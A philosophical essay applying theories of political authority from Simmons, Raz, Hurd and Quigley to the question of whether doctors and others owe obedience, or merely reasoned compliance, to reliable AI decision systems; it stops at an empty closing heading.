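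Someone watching them work would have trouble telling them apart, since they prescribe the same drugs and both follow the AI when they disagree with it. The complier has no general reason to prefer her own opinion, because when she and the AI disagree, the AI is right at least four times out of five. If she ignored it on a hunch and the patient suffered, she would have wronged the patient, not the AI, by gambling with his health.

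They differ in practice when the complier has strong evidence against a recommendation. Suppose she disagrees with the AI about a patient, and then a blood test result arrives that neither judgment took into account. There is no time to run the system again. Results like this one are ten times as likely when the AI's choice is wrong as when it is right. If the odds were 4 to 1 in the AI's favour before the test, they are now 4 to 10, so the AI's choice has about a 29 per cent chance of being right. The complier gives the other treatment. If the result had been only twice as likely when the AI was wrong, the odds would still be 4 to 2 in the AI's favour, and she would have followed its recommendation.

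The obedient doctor may follow it in both cases. Her duty might let her refuse a treatment that would obviously kill someone. But if it forbids her to act on her own view about which treatment is better, a blood test that changes her view doesn't release her from the duty. In cases like this she will give the wrong treatment about 71 per cent of the time.

This case against obedience depends on the complier knowing how strong her evidence is. If she thinks every odd test result is ten times as likely when the AI is wrong, and it is only twice as likely, she will override the AI when she shouldn't. The obedient doctor might then do better over a year, despite some painful mistakes. A sensible complier would keep count of how her overrides turned out. If most were wrong, she would have good reason to stop making them, and she would then act much like the obedient doctor.

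Compliance and obedience also differ when departing from an instruction would harm no one. In the evacuation example, suppose the last driver to leave town can see that the shorter road is empty and knows that no fire engines need it. Her assigned route was meant to prevent a jam, which can no longer happen because everyone else has left. A complier takes the shorter road and thinks no more about it, while an obedient driver stays on the longer one or feels that she needs an excuse for leaving it. Her scruple seems to serve no purpose, and in a wildfire it could be dangerous.

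Now suppose that an update cuts the AI's success rate from 95 to 75 per cent. Once the complier learns of this, she no longer has a general reason to follow the AI, because she is right more often than it is. If the rate had fallen only to 85 per cent, she would have carried on. The obedient doctor's response depends on where she thinks her duty came from. If it came from the AI's reliability, the duty should lapse too. If she thinks it came from the system's official position in the hospital, she may feel bound until somebody changes the policy.

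The complier has this advantage only if she finds out about the decline. A doctor who has followed every recommendation for a year may have stopped checking, and if so, she will follow a bad system for as long as her obedient colleague does. But she follows the AI because of its record, so she needs to keep checking that record, which an obedient person may not need to do.

### What compliance without obligation costs

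For most uses of AI, probably very little is lost if people follow the system without a duty to obey it. A patient needs the right treatment, and it makes no difference to him whether his doctor gave it out of obedience. A hospital that wants doctors to follow a good system can show them the system's results. If they still trust their own judgment too much, it can show them how their overrides turned out.

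Rejecting a duty to obey may even have benefits. Simmons suspects that people believe in a duty to obey the state partly because the belief suits those who hold power. A belief that users owed obedience to an AI would likewise suit the company that ran it. Simmons also thinks that selective disobedience might push states to become less coercive. Compliers could have a similar effect on AI companies, because a company has a strong reason to maintain its system's quality if users will leave when it gets worse.

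The harder cases involve many people. Suppose an AI system manages a town's water during a drought and tells each household how much it may use. One household watering its lawn at night makes no meaningful difference to the reservoir, but if most households do it, the town runs out. An obedient household saves water anyway, while a complier who considers only the effects of her own breach has almost no reason to, especially if nobody will catch her.

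She might say that it would be unfair to neighbours who are saving water. Simmons could agree if she had joined the scheme voluntarily, but not if the town had simply enrolled her. This is a weakness in his position, since a household that drinks from the shared reservoir while leaving the saving to everyone else does seem to treat its neighbours unfairly. But even if Simmons is wrong about fairness and each household has a duty to save its share, it doesn't follow that anyone owes the software obedience. The duty is to the neighbours, and the software calculates each household's share.

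The evacuation also raises a problem about trust. Each driver's reason to take her assigned road depends on most of the others taking theirs. If she suspects that they won't, her reason weakens, and other drivers who suspect the same of her may leave the plan too. A driver who felt bound to obey would be steadier, and the others could rely on her. So a plan that would work well if compliers trusted one another could collapse if they didn't, even if they were just as reasonable.

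A duty to obey the AI would solve this, but so would a promise among the drivers or a county law with fines for leaving the route. Even a philosophical anarchist has prudential reasons to avoid a fine, and the other drivers know that.

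## Raz's answer that authority serves those who follow it

Simmons thinks a state can serve people very well without acquiring any right to rule them. Raz disagrees. On his service conception, a state gains authority over people by serving them in the right way, whether or not they agreed to it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, notes that consent plays little role in Raz's account. A government that qualifies doesn't need it, and at most consent can give authority to a government that nearly qualifies without it.

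### Three theses and a later condition

Raz's main statement of the view is his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. Under its dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. An arbitrator settling a dispute between neighbours over a fence should base her decision on facts such as who paid for it and where the boundary runs. She shouldn't favour the neighbour who would be a more useful friend to her, because that reason applies to her and not to the neighbours.

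According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that her directives help you act on the reasons that apply to you. They do if you would probably comply with those reasons better by accepting her directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow the reasons directly. Her directives themselves don't count among these reasons. If they did, any dictator could pass the test, since people who accept his orders as binding will carry out more of them.

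According to Raz's pre-emption thesis, which Himma quotes in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007), a legitimate directive is a reason "not to be added to all other relevant reasons", since it should replace some of them. In the fence example, the arbitrator has already weighed the neighbours' claims, so a neighbour who adds her ruling to those claims counts them twice. And if he accepts the ruling only when his own weighing agrees with it, he might as well not have gone to an arbitrator.

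Pre-emption doesn't exclude reasons for doing what the directive requires, so an employee may follow a safety rule because she wants to be safe. Raz also lets people think about the excluded reasons as much as they like, provided they don't act on them.

*Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) describes two main ways a law can pass the test of normal justification. Its drafters may know more than the people it applies to, or the law may coordinate people, because each can safely assume that the others will follow it. The doctor's diagnostic system could pass in the first way, and the evacuation software mainly in the second.

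Authority of this kind varies from person to person. In one of Raz's examples, a pharmacologist knows enough about drugs that she wouldn't do better by deferring to the law about which ones are safe to take. The law may lack authority over her on that question but have it over her neighbour, and it may have authority over both of them on building standards. So Raz doesn't believe in a general duty to obey the law. Gur classes him as a moderate *a posteriori* anarchist, though Raz opposes Wolff's *a priori* anarchism.

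Raz later added an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Kirby connects this condition with the value Raz places on personal autonomy, which people exercise by choosing their projects, commitments and relationships. A matchmaking system might pick better husbands than its users would and still have no authority over whom they marry. The condition would also explain why a patient should decide how much nausea a few more months of life are worth, even if an AI could predict which choice he would regret less.

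A related reason to be careful about the normal justification thesis is that it concerns what people do and not why they do it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* gives the example of Aaron, who visits the hospital where his grandmother is a patient only because he hopes to run into someone he has a crush on. He does what he has reason to do, yet his visit doesn't show his grandmother proper respect. The same would be true if he went because an AI system told him to. But a patient with appendicitis loses nothing if his surgeon operates because an AI told her to, as long as she is right to operate.

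### How the doctor reasons

Raz's answer to Wolff depends on a distinction between first-order and second-order reasons. First-order reasons count directly for or against an action. For the doctor in the earlier example, her patient's symptoms, scans and history are first-order reasons for or against a treatment. Second-order reasons are reasons to act or not to act on other reasons. The doctor considers these when she asks whether she should act on her own weighing of the symptoms, scans and history.

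To answer it, she compares her record with the AI system's. She can understand this comparison without reading scans as well as the system does, just as a chess player can know that she would lose to a grandmaster without being one. She concludes that her patients will do better if she follows the system. The next day it recommends surgery for a patient she would have treated with drugs. She operates, though she may still think drugs look better and may discuss the case with a colleague.

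Raz thinks a person who accepts an authority uses her own reason throughout. In *The Problem of Authority*, he compares accepting an authority to keeping a promise, following advice or using a technical device. In each case, a person's own judgment leads her to do it, so she keeps what he calls her "ultimate self-reliance". For example, a sailor who trusts her compass over her sense of direction still decides where to sail.

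In an earlier essay, Raz accepted a principle that sounds much like Wolff's, that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgment of what one ought to do, all things considered. But the things to consider include second-order reasons. If the doctor judges that she ought to follow the system, she acts on her own judgment by following it. Raz thinks the anarchist wrongly assumes that an autonomous person decides every issue on its merits, when recognizing that someone else would decide better may be a wise use of autonomy.

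This is a good answer to much of what Wolff says, because it explains how someone could take seriously the duty to find out what she ought to do and still defer. (Hurd denies that second-order reasons can make it rational to act against the balance of first-order reasons. If she is right, the answer fails.)

But the doctor does give something up. Gur points out that Raz doesn't deny the moral status that Wolff gives to autonomy, and thinks some of the conflict remains even if Raz is right. The doctor's case shows why. She exercises her autonomy when she decides which judge to trust, but after that she no longer decides whether a patient should have surgery. She and a colleague who reaches his own decision about each patient both act on their own judgment all things considered, but it would be odd to say that she decides as much for herself as he does.

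Gur's criticism would defeat Raz's answer if people had an absolute duty to make every decision themselves. Wolff didn't show that they have such a duty, so Raz can admit that deference takes away some autonomy and say that it is often still worthwhile. But he can't also say, without qualification, that nobody who follows a legitimate authority gives up any autonomy. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality (2019)* makes the stronger claim that authority as Raz describes it is incompatible with any plausible idea of rationality and autonomy.

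Without the independence condition, Raz's reply to Wolff would permit something very like the surrender that worried Wolff. Suppose an eighteen-year-old finds good evidence that an AI system makes better decisions than she does about almost everything, and resolves to follow it for the rest of her life. She is acting on her judgment of what she should do, all things considered, so Raz's principle of autonomy gives her no reason to stop. Only the independence condition does, because it is important that she make her own decisions about her friendships and career.

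### The doctor who doesn't believe the figures

Raz's comparison with promises and devices assumes that the doctor recognises the system as better than she is. He later wrote that authorities must be knowable to the people under them. If those people can't reliably tell who has authority, they can't reliably improve their actions by following that authority.

Kirby asks whether people subject to an authority must believe that it qualifies, and finds support for both answers in Raz's writings. When Raz defends the self-reliance of people who follow authorities, the belief seems essential, because their own judgment leads them to obey. But Raz also holds that a government acting on true principles has authority over citizens who sincerely reject those principles. He says Nazis and religious extremists are "the people we need a government to control". Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose between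 these positions.

The same choice arises for a doctor who doubts the AI. Suppose the system's record is genuine, but she thinks its seller has inflated the figures, and she overestimates her own record. If the system has authority only over doctors who believe it is reliable, it has none over her, although she is the sort of doctor who would gain most from following it. If her belief isn't required, she may have a duty to follow the system, but she wouldn't be exercising her judgment by doing so, because she thinks the system is no good.

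An intermediate position requires only that she be able to find out, through inquiries that are reasonable given the stakes, that the system is better. Kirby considers this position for governments and rejects it. People have inquired into abortion and animal rights for a long time without agreeing, so a government that acts on a contested view about such issues couldn't count on its citizens to discover that it is right.

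It works much better for the doctor. She can have an independent hospital test the system on old cases whose outcomes are known, and if she refuses to look at the results, it doesn't seem unfair to say the system still has authority over her. But nobody can test an AI's answers to moral questions this way, because people disagree about which answers are correct. Placani (2021) doubts that even ordinary authorities can meet the knowability condition. An AI that gave moral instructions would probably fail it, however good its instructions were.

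### Quigley's case for habits

Quigley accepts Raz's standard for justifying authority, but argues that it doesn't support exclusionary reasons.

In one of Quigley's examples, a government responds to a pandemic by dividing its territory into districts and forbidding travel between them. The policy is reasonable, and so is the slow process for getting a waiver. A woman lives beside a boundary, and someone she loves lives a few streets away on the other side, suffering from an unrelated illness without proper care. She could easily help, and Quigley thinks she should obviously go. Yet she is no expert on pandemics and would generally do better to follow the rules than to judge them for herself, so it seems that the law has authority over her and she should stay at home.

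She knows without any expertise that the boundary's exact position is partly arbitrary, since it had to be drawn somewhere, and that the person she loves needs her. Quigley calls such knowledge accidental expertise. The doctor had it earlier when a blood test arrived that the AI system hadn't seen.

Sometimes a directive itself contains evidence that it is mistaken. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were useful only for medical staff and for people who knew or strongly suspected they had the virus. But medical staff would wear masks even when they weren't infected, so it made little sense to claim that masks wouldn't help anyone else. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, criticised the guidance in the *New York Times* in March 2020, and the agency changed its position in April. A doctor could detect an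 AI's mistake in the same way if it recommended surgery, then recommended against it when she entered the same facts in a different order.

Raz held that people should normally follow a legitimate authority even when it is wrong, because they can't pick out its mistakes well enough to do better. He allowed exceptions for mistakes so clear that a person can see them without going back over the reasoning. If the system recommends a thousand times the usual dose, for example, the doctor can refuse without working out the right dose.

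Quigley replies that many mistakes fall between hidden and obvious. They are suspicious, in that they give a person good reason to stop and think but don't determine what she will conclude. In one of Quigley's examples from war, a bomber pilot late in the Second World War is troubled by an order to destroy a city, but he has also heard the argument that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. It won't help him much to know that he may disobey orders that violate human rights. To tell whether this order does, he may have to judge whether the attack is proportionate, and soldiers are supposed to defer on that kind of question.

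This leaves Raz with a dilemma. If the pilot must defer in suspicious cases, he may have to do something terrible that he could have seen was wrong with a little thought. If the authority's domain excludes such cases, he has to work out whether he is in one, which requires weighing the reasons that a legitimate order would have barred him from acting on.

Raz considered and rejected the natural compromise of partial deference, in which the doctor would treat the AI's verdict as stronger than it looks to her, say by 20 per cent, and then weigh it with everything else. He argued that whenever she still overrode the verdict, she would be relying on her own judgment, which was no better than before and so worse than the authority's. Quigley points out that this argument assumes she has no other relevant information. If she does have some, she can require a high level of confidence before she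 disobeys, perhaps 75 per cent, and some of her overrides will then be well founded.

Raz also worried that people are biased and would find special circumstances whenever a rule was inconvenient. This is a serious worry about doctors as well, but it also applies to Raz's own view, which requires people to judge in which areas they are experts and so not under the law's authority. Someone who overestimates her judgment in a single case could easily overestimate her expertise in a whole subject.

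Quigley's alternative is habitual obedience. A commuter takes the same route to work every day without thinking about it. She doesn't check for roadworks each morning, but she reconsiders if she hears about some. Similarly, a citizen can follow traffic laws without deliberating until something unusual happens, such as having to get someone to hospital. She then deliberates freely and may act on any reason she finds. An exclusionary reason, by contrast, would require her to keep certain considerations from affecting her decision even while she was thinking about them.

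That can lead to strange results. Quigley imagines an employee who may leave early when her work is done, but who has a sensible policy of not thinking about whether to do so. While discussing the policy over lunch, she uses that day as an example and realises it would be an ideal day to leave early. If the policy gives her an exclusionary reason, she must stay at her desk with nothing to do, because she wasn't supposed to act on such thoughts. Yet the policy was meant to save her the trouble of deliberating, which she has already done.

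For law, Quigley's view seems better than strict exclusion. Most people follow most laws without noticing, and they rarely come across a suspicious one. The view seems less suited to the doctor. She and the AI system disagree in at least 15 cases out of 100, and if every disagreement interrupted her habit, she would be back to using her own judgment in the cases where the system's help matters. Quigley could answer that the doctor may still decide to defer after thinking it over. That is true, but she would have to be modest just when she feels sure that the system is wrong. It would be better if only new evidence interrupted her habit, and not mere disagreement. She would then stop and think because of the blood test, but not because she feels that the patient doesn't look like a surgical case. In practice this is close to what Raz recommends, except that she never has to ignore something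 she knows.

Quigley is willing to call this a modest theory of authority or a form of scepticism about it. But a habit isn't a duty, and a doctor who departed from her habit might have done nothing wrong.

### An AI with authority

Raz wrote about authority between people, but under his normal justification thesis, an authority's legitimacy depends on how well its subjects act when they follow it. The diagnostic system does very well by that standard. It also seems to meet the independence condition, since it matters more to the patient that the doctor is right than that the doctor decides for herself.

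Two obstacles remain. First, a compass also helps people who follow it, but nobody thinks it has authority over them, because it doesn't tell anyone to do anything. An AI system at least produces sentences such as "operate today", although Himma would deny that these are commands unless a person stands behind them. Second, Kirby takes the dependence thesis to require that an authority itself try to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects, and it is debatable whether an AI system tries to do anything. A system that a hospital had tuned to save money would certainly fail to satisfy the thesis, since its recommendations would rest partly on the hospital's interests.

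Suppose that a system overcomes both obstacles. On Raz's view, its recommendation to operate would give the doctor a new reason to operate and a reason not to act on her own preference for drugs. For Raz, a duty is this combination of reasons. So she would have a duty to operate because the system recommended it, even if no hospital had adopted the system and she had never agreed to follow it. A specialist who was right 97 times out of 100 would have no such duty. But if an update made the system right 99 times out of 100, the gain in reliability alone would turn it from an adviser into an authority for the specialist, and she would have the duty too, at least once she was able to find out about the improvement.

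Reliability alone would not give the evacuation software authority over a driver, because even a perfect plan would have no authority if everyone else ignored it. The 2019 critique of Raz also denies that people need a legitimate authority in his sense to solve coordination problems. Quigley adds that achieving coordination can't be enough to make an authority legitimate, because tyrants achieve it too.

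In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that many people had found his account implausible, and that it might seem to rely on too few ideas. The diagnostic system shows why they might find it implausible. Kirby reports that, for Raz, a duty to obey an authority is in some sense owed to that authority. But it is very hard to believe that a doctor who ignores the system wrongs the software as well as her patient. A defender of Raz could reply that she owes the duty only to the patient. The system would then have much less than a right to be obeyed, although its recommendation would still be more than advice.

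## Hurd's argument that a command cannot make an act rational or right

Raz's answer to the anarchist depends on second-order reasons. When the doctor operates on a patient she would have treated with drugs, Raz thinks she is rational because she has a good reason not to act on her own view of the case. In *Challenging Authority*, Hurd argues that nobody ever has such a reason. If Hurd is right, a person who goes against the balance of reasons because an authority told her to is irrational, however legitimate the authority.

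Hurd thinks this problem is more basic than the one Wolff found. Wolff objects to obedience because it means giving up one's own judgment. But judging for oneself means responding to reasons, so in her view the conflict he noticed is really between obedience and rationality. Her version also doesn't depend on a duty to be autonomous, the part of Wolff's argument that he supported least.

### A business deal late at night

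Raz and Leslie Green, a legal philosopher who defends a similar view, both use the example of someone exhausted after a long day who must answer a business proposal by the end of the evening. The proposal offers large benefits and a worrying amount of risk. It looks good to her, but she doubts that she is fit to assess it. Raz and Green treat her tiredness as a second-order reason, which is a reason not to act on her assessment rather than a reason against the proposal itself. They conclude that she should say no, even though the first-order reasons seem to her to favour saying yes.

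Hurd replies that tiredness is a reason for the investor to believe she may have missed something, not a reason for action. Suppose the deal looks as though it will earn her $100,000, but she knows that only half the deals that look this good to her late at night would earn that much, and the other half would cost her $200,000. Accepting such a deal loses her $50,000 on average. She should turn it down for the ordinary reason that it is a bad bet, and she doesn't have to ignore any reasons to reach that conclusion.

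This account of the example is convincing. Green anticipated the objection and called it "troublesome", but Hurd thinks he never answered it. A defender of Raz could insist that the tired woman still sets her own assessment aside, but she does so only because it is poor evidence. If the contract let her cancel within a week at no cost, she could see that even when tired, and it would be silly to exclude that fact from her decision.

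Promises look like better examples. Hurd imagines a man who promises to look after his mother so that his sister can take a holiday. The mother dislikes being alone and is frightened of having a stranger care for her. After a few days he tires of the job and hires a companion. Many people would say he hasn't taken his promise seriously, because it should have stopped him from acting on his own inconvenience at all.

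Hurd answers that this shows how people feel about promises, not that it is rational to keep one when the balance of reasons is against it. Anyone who doubts that a law can make it rational to act against that balance should have the same doubt about a promise. She accepts that philosophers may have to rethink promising as well as law.

That is a serious drawback. Hurd could perhaps explain what the son did wrong by pointing to ordinary reasons, such as his mother's fear and his sister's reliance on him. Such reasons less easily explain why someone should keep a promise to a friend who has since died, and most people are probably more certain that he should keep it than they are of any general principle about the balance of reasons.

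### Nine steps

Hurd thinks good examples are scarce because the idea of a protected reason, on which Raz's account of commands depends, is incoherent. Her argument goes like this:

1. If a command bars someone from acting on the reasons against an act, then in practice it also bars her from considering them.
2. If it does that, then in practice it also bars her from considering any reasons for the act apart from the command.
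3. So once she has received a command, the only reason she should consider is that someone commanded the act.
4. If an act is rational solely because someone commanded it, then any act is rational once someone commands it, including standing on one's head or flying a kamikaze mission.
5. If, on the other hand, an act is rational only when it meets some other requirement, then the command can't justify it by itself.
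6. Some commanded acts are not rational, so no act is rational solely because someone commanded it.
7. So an act is rational only when it meets some other requirement.
8. So to act rationally, a person must act for reasons other than the command.
9. So it is irrational to act on an exclusionary reason.

Steps 4 to 7 follow the pattern of an old question in theology, whether an act is right because God commands it or God commands it because it is right. On the first view, any atrocity would be right if God commanded it. On the second, the act's rightness comes from something other than the command. Hurd thinks that defenders of practical authority face the same choice. If commands make acts rational, the Gestapo's extermination orders made extermination rational. If something else makes acts rational, a person whose only reason is the command lacks the reason that makes the act rational.

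Hurd's argument is about what could justify an act, not about whether directives are useful. On her view, a correct directive can tell people something they didn't know, and people often can't ignore mistaken directives because they can't tell which ones are mistaken. So the slogan that a correct directive adds nothing and a mistaken one should be ignored, which is not one of her nine steps, isn't a very good summary of her argument.

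Raz would reject the first two steps, since he lets people think about excluded reasons as long as they don't act on them. Hurd replies that considering reasons one can't act on is pointless, and also risky, because people can't choose which of their reasons will move them. But it can be useful, since a doctor who keeps thinking about a case after deciding to follow the AI system may find an error that she can report to its maker. The second step is weaker still. Hurd says that once a person has a sufficient reason to act, she needs no others, but she may still consider reasons she doesn't need. Step 3 is therefore too strong.

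The rest of the argument could survive without step 3, because Raz does think that a command can settle what it is rational to do. Step 5 has a more serious gap. A pharmacist may hand over a controlled drug if a licensed doctor has signed a prescription. The signature isn't enough by itself, since anyone can sign a piece of paper, but it doesn't follow that the signature makes no difference. The doctor's licence and signature together make it lawful to hand over the drug. Similarly, a command might make an act rational when the person who gives it has legitimate authority, and make no difference otherwise.

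### Commands from a legitimate authority

Hurd expects this reply and spends much of the article on it. She lets Raz revise step 4 to cover only the commands of a legitimate authority acting within its jurisdiction. A citizen would then first weigh the reasons for accepting the authority, and afterwards follow its directives without weighing each one's merits.

Hurd argues that a citizen can't stop weighing reasons for herself, even though an authority's commands were supposed to replace that weighing. To know that she does better by following an authority, as Raz's normal justification thesis requires, she must work out what she has most reason to do in each case and compare her answer with the authority's. A trial period isn't enough, because an authority that did well last year may do badly this year, so she must keep comparing for as long as the authority claims to be legitimate.

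Raz had tried to avoid this with his exception for clear mistakes, which people can see without redoing the authority's work. In his example, someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The answer is clearly wrong, though perhaps not by much. Another answer might be wrong by thousands, but she would have to redo the whole sum to find out. Hurd objects that a calculator might get all the easy sums right and go wrong only on long ones. Its record on easy sums would make it look reliable when it wasn't.

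Hurd is right about easy sums, but the owner can test the calculator on a random sample of hard ones. If it gets one hard sum in five wrong, the chance that a sample of thirty will reveal no error is 0.8 to the power of 30, or about 1 in 800. A hospital can test a diagnostic system in the same way on difficult cases whose outcomes it knows. The hospital has to repeat the test after each update, so Hurd is right that the checking never ends. But it can limit the checking to a small share of cases, and doctors can follow the system in the others.

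Hurd needs something like this herself. She thinks people can reasonably rely on experts, which they could hardly do if they had to become experts before they could recognise one. She answers that they can ask, without judging the answer themselves, whether someone is properly motivated and has better resources than they do for finding it. If that is good enough for trusting someone's advice, it seems good enough for deciding whether they would do better by following that person's directives.

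This doesn't show that practical authority is possible. If the doctor knows from a sample that the system is reliable, its recommendations are excellent evidence about what she should do. It isn't obvious why she would also need a reason to exclude other considerations. Hurd's treatment of the tired businesswoman supports her argument better here than her claim that people would have to check every case.

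Hurd also makes this argument about jurisdiction. On her reading of Raz, an authority stays within its jurisdiction only when its laws rest on reasons that already applied to the people it directs, and they can't tell whether a law meets this condition without weighing those reasons. Some limits on jurisdiction are much easier to recognise, though. If a company tested its diagnostic system only on adults, a doctor can see, without weighing the merits of surgery, that the results don't cover a six-year-old.

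### Exceptions, scope and weight

A defender of Raz could also say that people can still think about whether a command applies after they receive it. People who give orders rarely mean them to be followed in a disaster, so the orders may have unstated exceptions. Hurd replies that if there were an exception whenever an order conflicted with the balance of reasons, orders would never change what anyone should do. If there are exceptions in only some of these cases, people have to weigh the reasons to find out which cases those are.

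A command may instead exclude only some reasons. When a mother tells her son to take his umbrella, she may exclude his embarrassment but not the fact that the umbrella is broken or belongs to somebody else. Hurd asks how the boy could know which reasons she was excluding, since she didn't list them. Under the normal justification thesis, he should exclude embarrassment if he would act better in the long run by ignoring it. To find out, he would have to compare all the decisions in which he counted embarrassment with all those in which he didn't, and update the comparison each time. Hurd describes this as having to "balance our balances".

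That would be absurd, but people don't need such an elaborate method. A boy can see that an umbrella is broken without deciding how bad it would be to look silly. Rough limits like this are sometimes misplaced, and then Hurd's objection has more force, as it does for Quigley's bomber pilot.

Stephen Perry, another critic of Raz, suggested that a law might reduce the weight of opposing reasons without excluding them. Hurd asks how passing a law could do that. If a legislature closes a short cut, the ten minutes the short cut would have saved are worth as much to a driver as they were the day before. An AI's verdict can properly lead a doctor to give less weight to her own impression of a patient, but only because the verdict is evidence that her impression is misleading.

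### Breaking a rule when one knows better

Raz defends following an authority as the policy that does best overall, even though it sometimes leads people to act wrongly. Hurd attacks this defence in a footnote. Suppose an authority weighs the reasons badly and makes a bad law. Someone who obeys it acts against the balance of reasons, so she acts rationally one time fewer over the long run. Hurd concludes that the aim of acting rationally as often as possible can't justify obeying that law.

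The argument looks weak when applied to the doctor. The AI system is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, so if she always follows it, she scores 5 points lower than she would by following it only when it is right. But she can't do that because she doesn't know which cases those are. If she has nothing else to go on, she can score 95 by following the system or 80 by following her own judgment.

Hurd also seems to have changed what she means by the balance of reasons. When she introduces the paradox, she says that rational people act on the reasons available to them. In the footnote, rationality depends on whether the authority has weighed the reasons correctly, which a person may have no way of knowing. A doctor who gave the treatment that all the evidence supported would then be irrational whenever it turned out to be wrong. Under Hurd's first account, the doctor is rational to follow the system even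 in the five cases where it is wrong.

The objection is much stronger against someone who *knows* that a directive is mistaken and follows it anyway for the sake of her policy. Hurd addresses this issue in a later essay, *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn’t)* (2005). She says that if the reasons for breaking a rule outweigh all the reasons for following it, breaking it is "no more significant than would be the breaking of a stick".

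Hurd doesn't expect to break many rules. Her reasons for following them overlap with those Simmons gives for complying with the law, but she adds others. One is that other people may copy a rule-breaker whose judgment is better than theirs. She usually jaywalks, but not when she is with her children, because they can't yet tell when it is safe. Another reason is equality. If her colleagues grade on a curve, she has some reason to do the same, even if she thinks it will make her students' grades less accurate.

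Critics worry that people who feel free to reconsider rules will break them too often, because they judge badly or because they are tempted. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro proposed a remedy based on the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Shapiro suggested that submitting to an authority might bind a person in a similar way, by keeping the reasons for disobeying out of her mind or by making her feel too guilty to act on them.

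Hurd doubts that anyone can bind themselves by an act of will. If Ulysses could have done so, he wouldn't have needed a real rope. She also thinks it would be a bad skill to have. She would rather her children lived with their own mistakes than learned to repress their doubts about someone else's.

People can, however, change their circumstances. Hurd lets someone else drive whenever she can, so that she isn't in a position to second-guess red lights. In the same way, the doctor could ask the pharmacy to fill the AI system's prescriptions without waiting for her approval. This might be wise if she knew that she overrode the system too often. It would not give her a reason to ignore what she knew, but it would stop her knowledge from affecting the decision, which would be dangerous if a new blood test arrived.

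### The moral version

Hurd's 1991 article is mainly about rationality. *Moral Combat* (Hurd, 1999) makes the moral claim that the law cannot require people to do what morality forbids. The book starts from a puzzle about punishment. A citizen may be morally required to disobey an unjust law, such as a ban on feeding refugees, while a judge may be morally required to punish her for it. Their legal roles would then put them in conflict even if both did what they ought to do.

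In Hurd's account, the puzzle arises from three assumptions: the law sometimes differs from morality, morality doesn't depend on what individuals or communities believe, and the law's authority is separate from morality's. If a law always gave citizens an overriding reason to obey, the puzzle would disappear, because the woman who fed the refugees would simply have done wrong and the judge would have no reason for regret. Hurd rejects this solution in the third chapter, *The Indefensibility of Practical Authority*, where she denies that law overrides morality when they conflict.

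Raz wrote that some people might act on the right reasons more successfully if they always obeyed a just government, even when its directives were "morally reprehensible". He made an exception for directives so immoral that no legitimate government could issue them.

Hurd seems to be right on this point. A source's reliability can make it reasonable to follow a bad directive, but it can't make the directive good. In the five cases out of a hundred where the AI system is wrong, the doctor who follows it gives her patient the wrong treatment. She may have behaved impeccably, and nobody should blame her, but the system's recommendation didn't make the treatment right for the patient.

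But the moral claim doesn't show that commands never create duties. Morality often permits more than one option, such as filing taxes in April or in June. Someone could agree that law can never require what is wrong and still think that it can turn an optional act into a duty. To rule that out, Hurd needs her broader 1991 argument that commands don't give people new reasons at all.

### What is left for the law to do

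Before reaching her own view, Hurd considers a compromise. A mother whose son has just refuted her claim to practical authority could tell him to treat her order to take an umbrella as a weighty request, because he owes her a great deal and doing what she asks is a good way to repay her. He could still weigh her request against his other reasons, but he would nearly always have to take the umbrella, so he would behave as if she had practical authority.

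Hurd finds nothing incoherent in this, but she can't find anything that would give laws the same weight. She rejects arguments from gratitude, reciprocity and consent, as well as John Rawls's argument from a duty to support just institutions. Even a democratic vote doesn't help, in her view, because taking part is pointless unless it leads to better decisions. But people can have other reasons to vote. A family that can't agree on where to go on holiday may vote because voting is fair, without supposing that the majority has better taste. By 2005, Hurd was more sympathetic to democracy. She allowed that settling a dispute peacefully can matter more than settling it correctly, and that people may then have good reason to comply with a result they think is wrong.

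So laws can have at most theoretical authority. If a legislature decides that all contracts must be in writing, its decision may be good evidence that written contracts prevent fraud and make it easier to prove what people agreed to. These are the reasons to put a contract in writing, and they existed before the legislature acted. Similarly, a majority's support for a law could be evidence that the law is morally right if majorities are more reliable than individuals about morality, which Hurd doesn't claim to have shown.

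Hurd's opponents might ask whether the nine steps would also rule out advice. If a command excludes reasons for action, perhaps an expert's advice excludes reasons for belief, and then it would be irrational to believe anything on an expert's word. Hurd answers that people can add advice to the rest of their evidence. Donald Regan, a philosopher whose view of law is close to hers, had given an account of rules that suggests they cannot. On his account, when a lawyer tells a client that her will needs two witnesses, his advice sums up the law books, so if she counts the books and the advice separately, she counts the same evidence twice.

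Hurd replies that by this reasoning nobody could consider both the thermometer and the ice on the lake when deciding whether it is cold, since the cold causes both. That is a good reply to the claim that people must choose between them, but double-counting is still a mistake. Suppose a shadow on a scan makes surgery three times as likely to be right as drugs. The AI system has already taken the shadow into account, and when it recommends surgery in cases like this one, it is right 19 times out of 20. If the doctor treats the shadow as separate evidence, she will multiply 3 by 19 and get odds of 57 to 1 in favour of surgery, or about 98 per cent. But if the system has used all the information in the shadow, the probability is still 95 per cent.

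Hurd also discusses advice that people are in no position to question, as when a physician tells a patient who knows no medicine that only a certain diet will save his life. The patient can reasonably stop thinking about it, but Hurd says the advice itself doesn't require him to exclude other evidence. He can stop because people can stop looking for evidence about anything once what they have is good enough compared with what they might still find. For example, someone who has watched a bumblebee fly can ignore an argument that bumblebees can't.

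A legislature may still have reason to pretend that its laws are more than advice. Larry Alexander, a legal theorist who agrees with Hurd that laws have only theoretical authority, points out that citizens who know this will disobey when they disagree. If their mistakes would be more serious than the legislature's, the legislature might do better to claim practical authority anyway and punish people who don't comply. Hurd calls this the most sophisticated defence of punishing civil disobedience that she knows, but says it concerns how law should guide people, not what authority it has. A hospital might reason as Alexander does and issue the AI system's recommendations as orders. That could save lives if its doctors were overconfident, but the hospital would have to mislead them about why they should follow the system.

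### What the doctor learns from the AI

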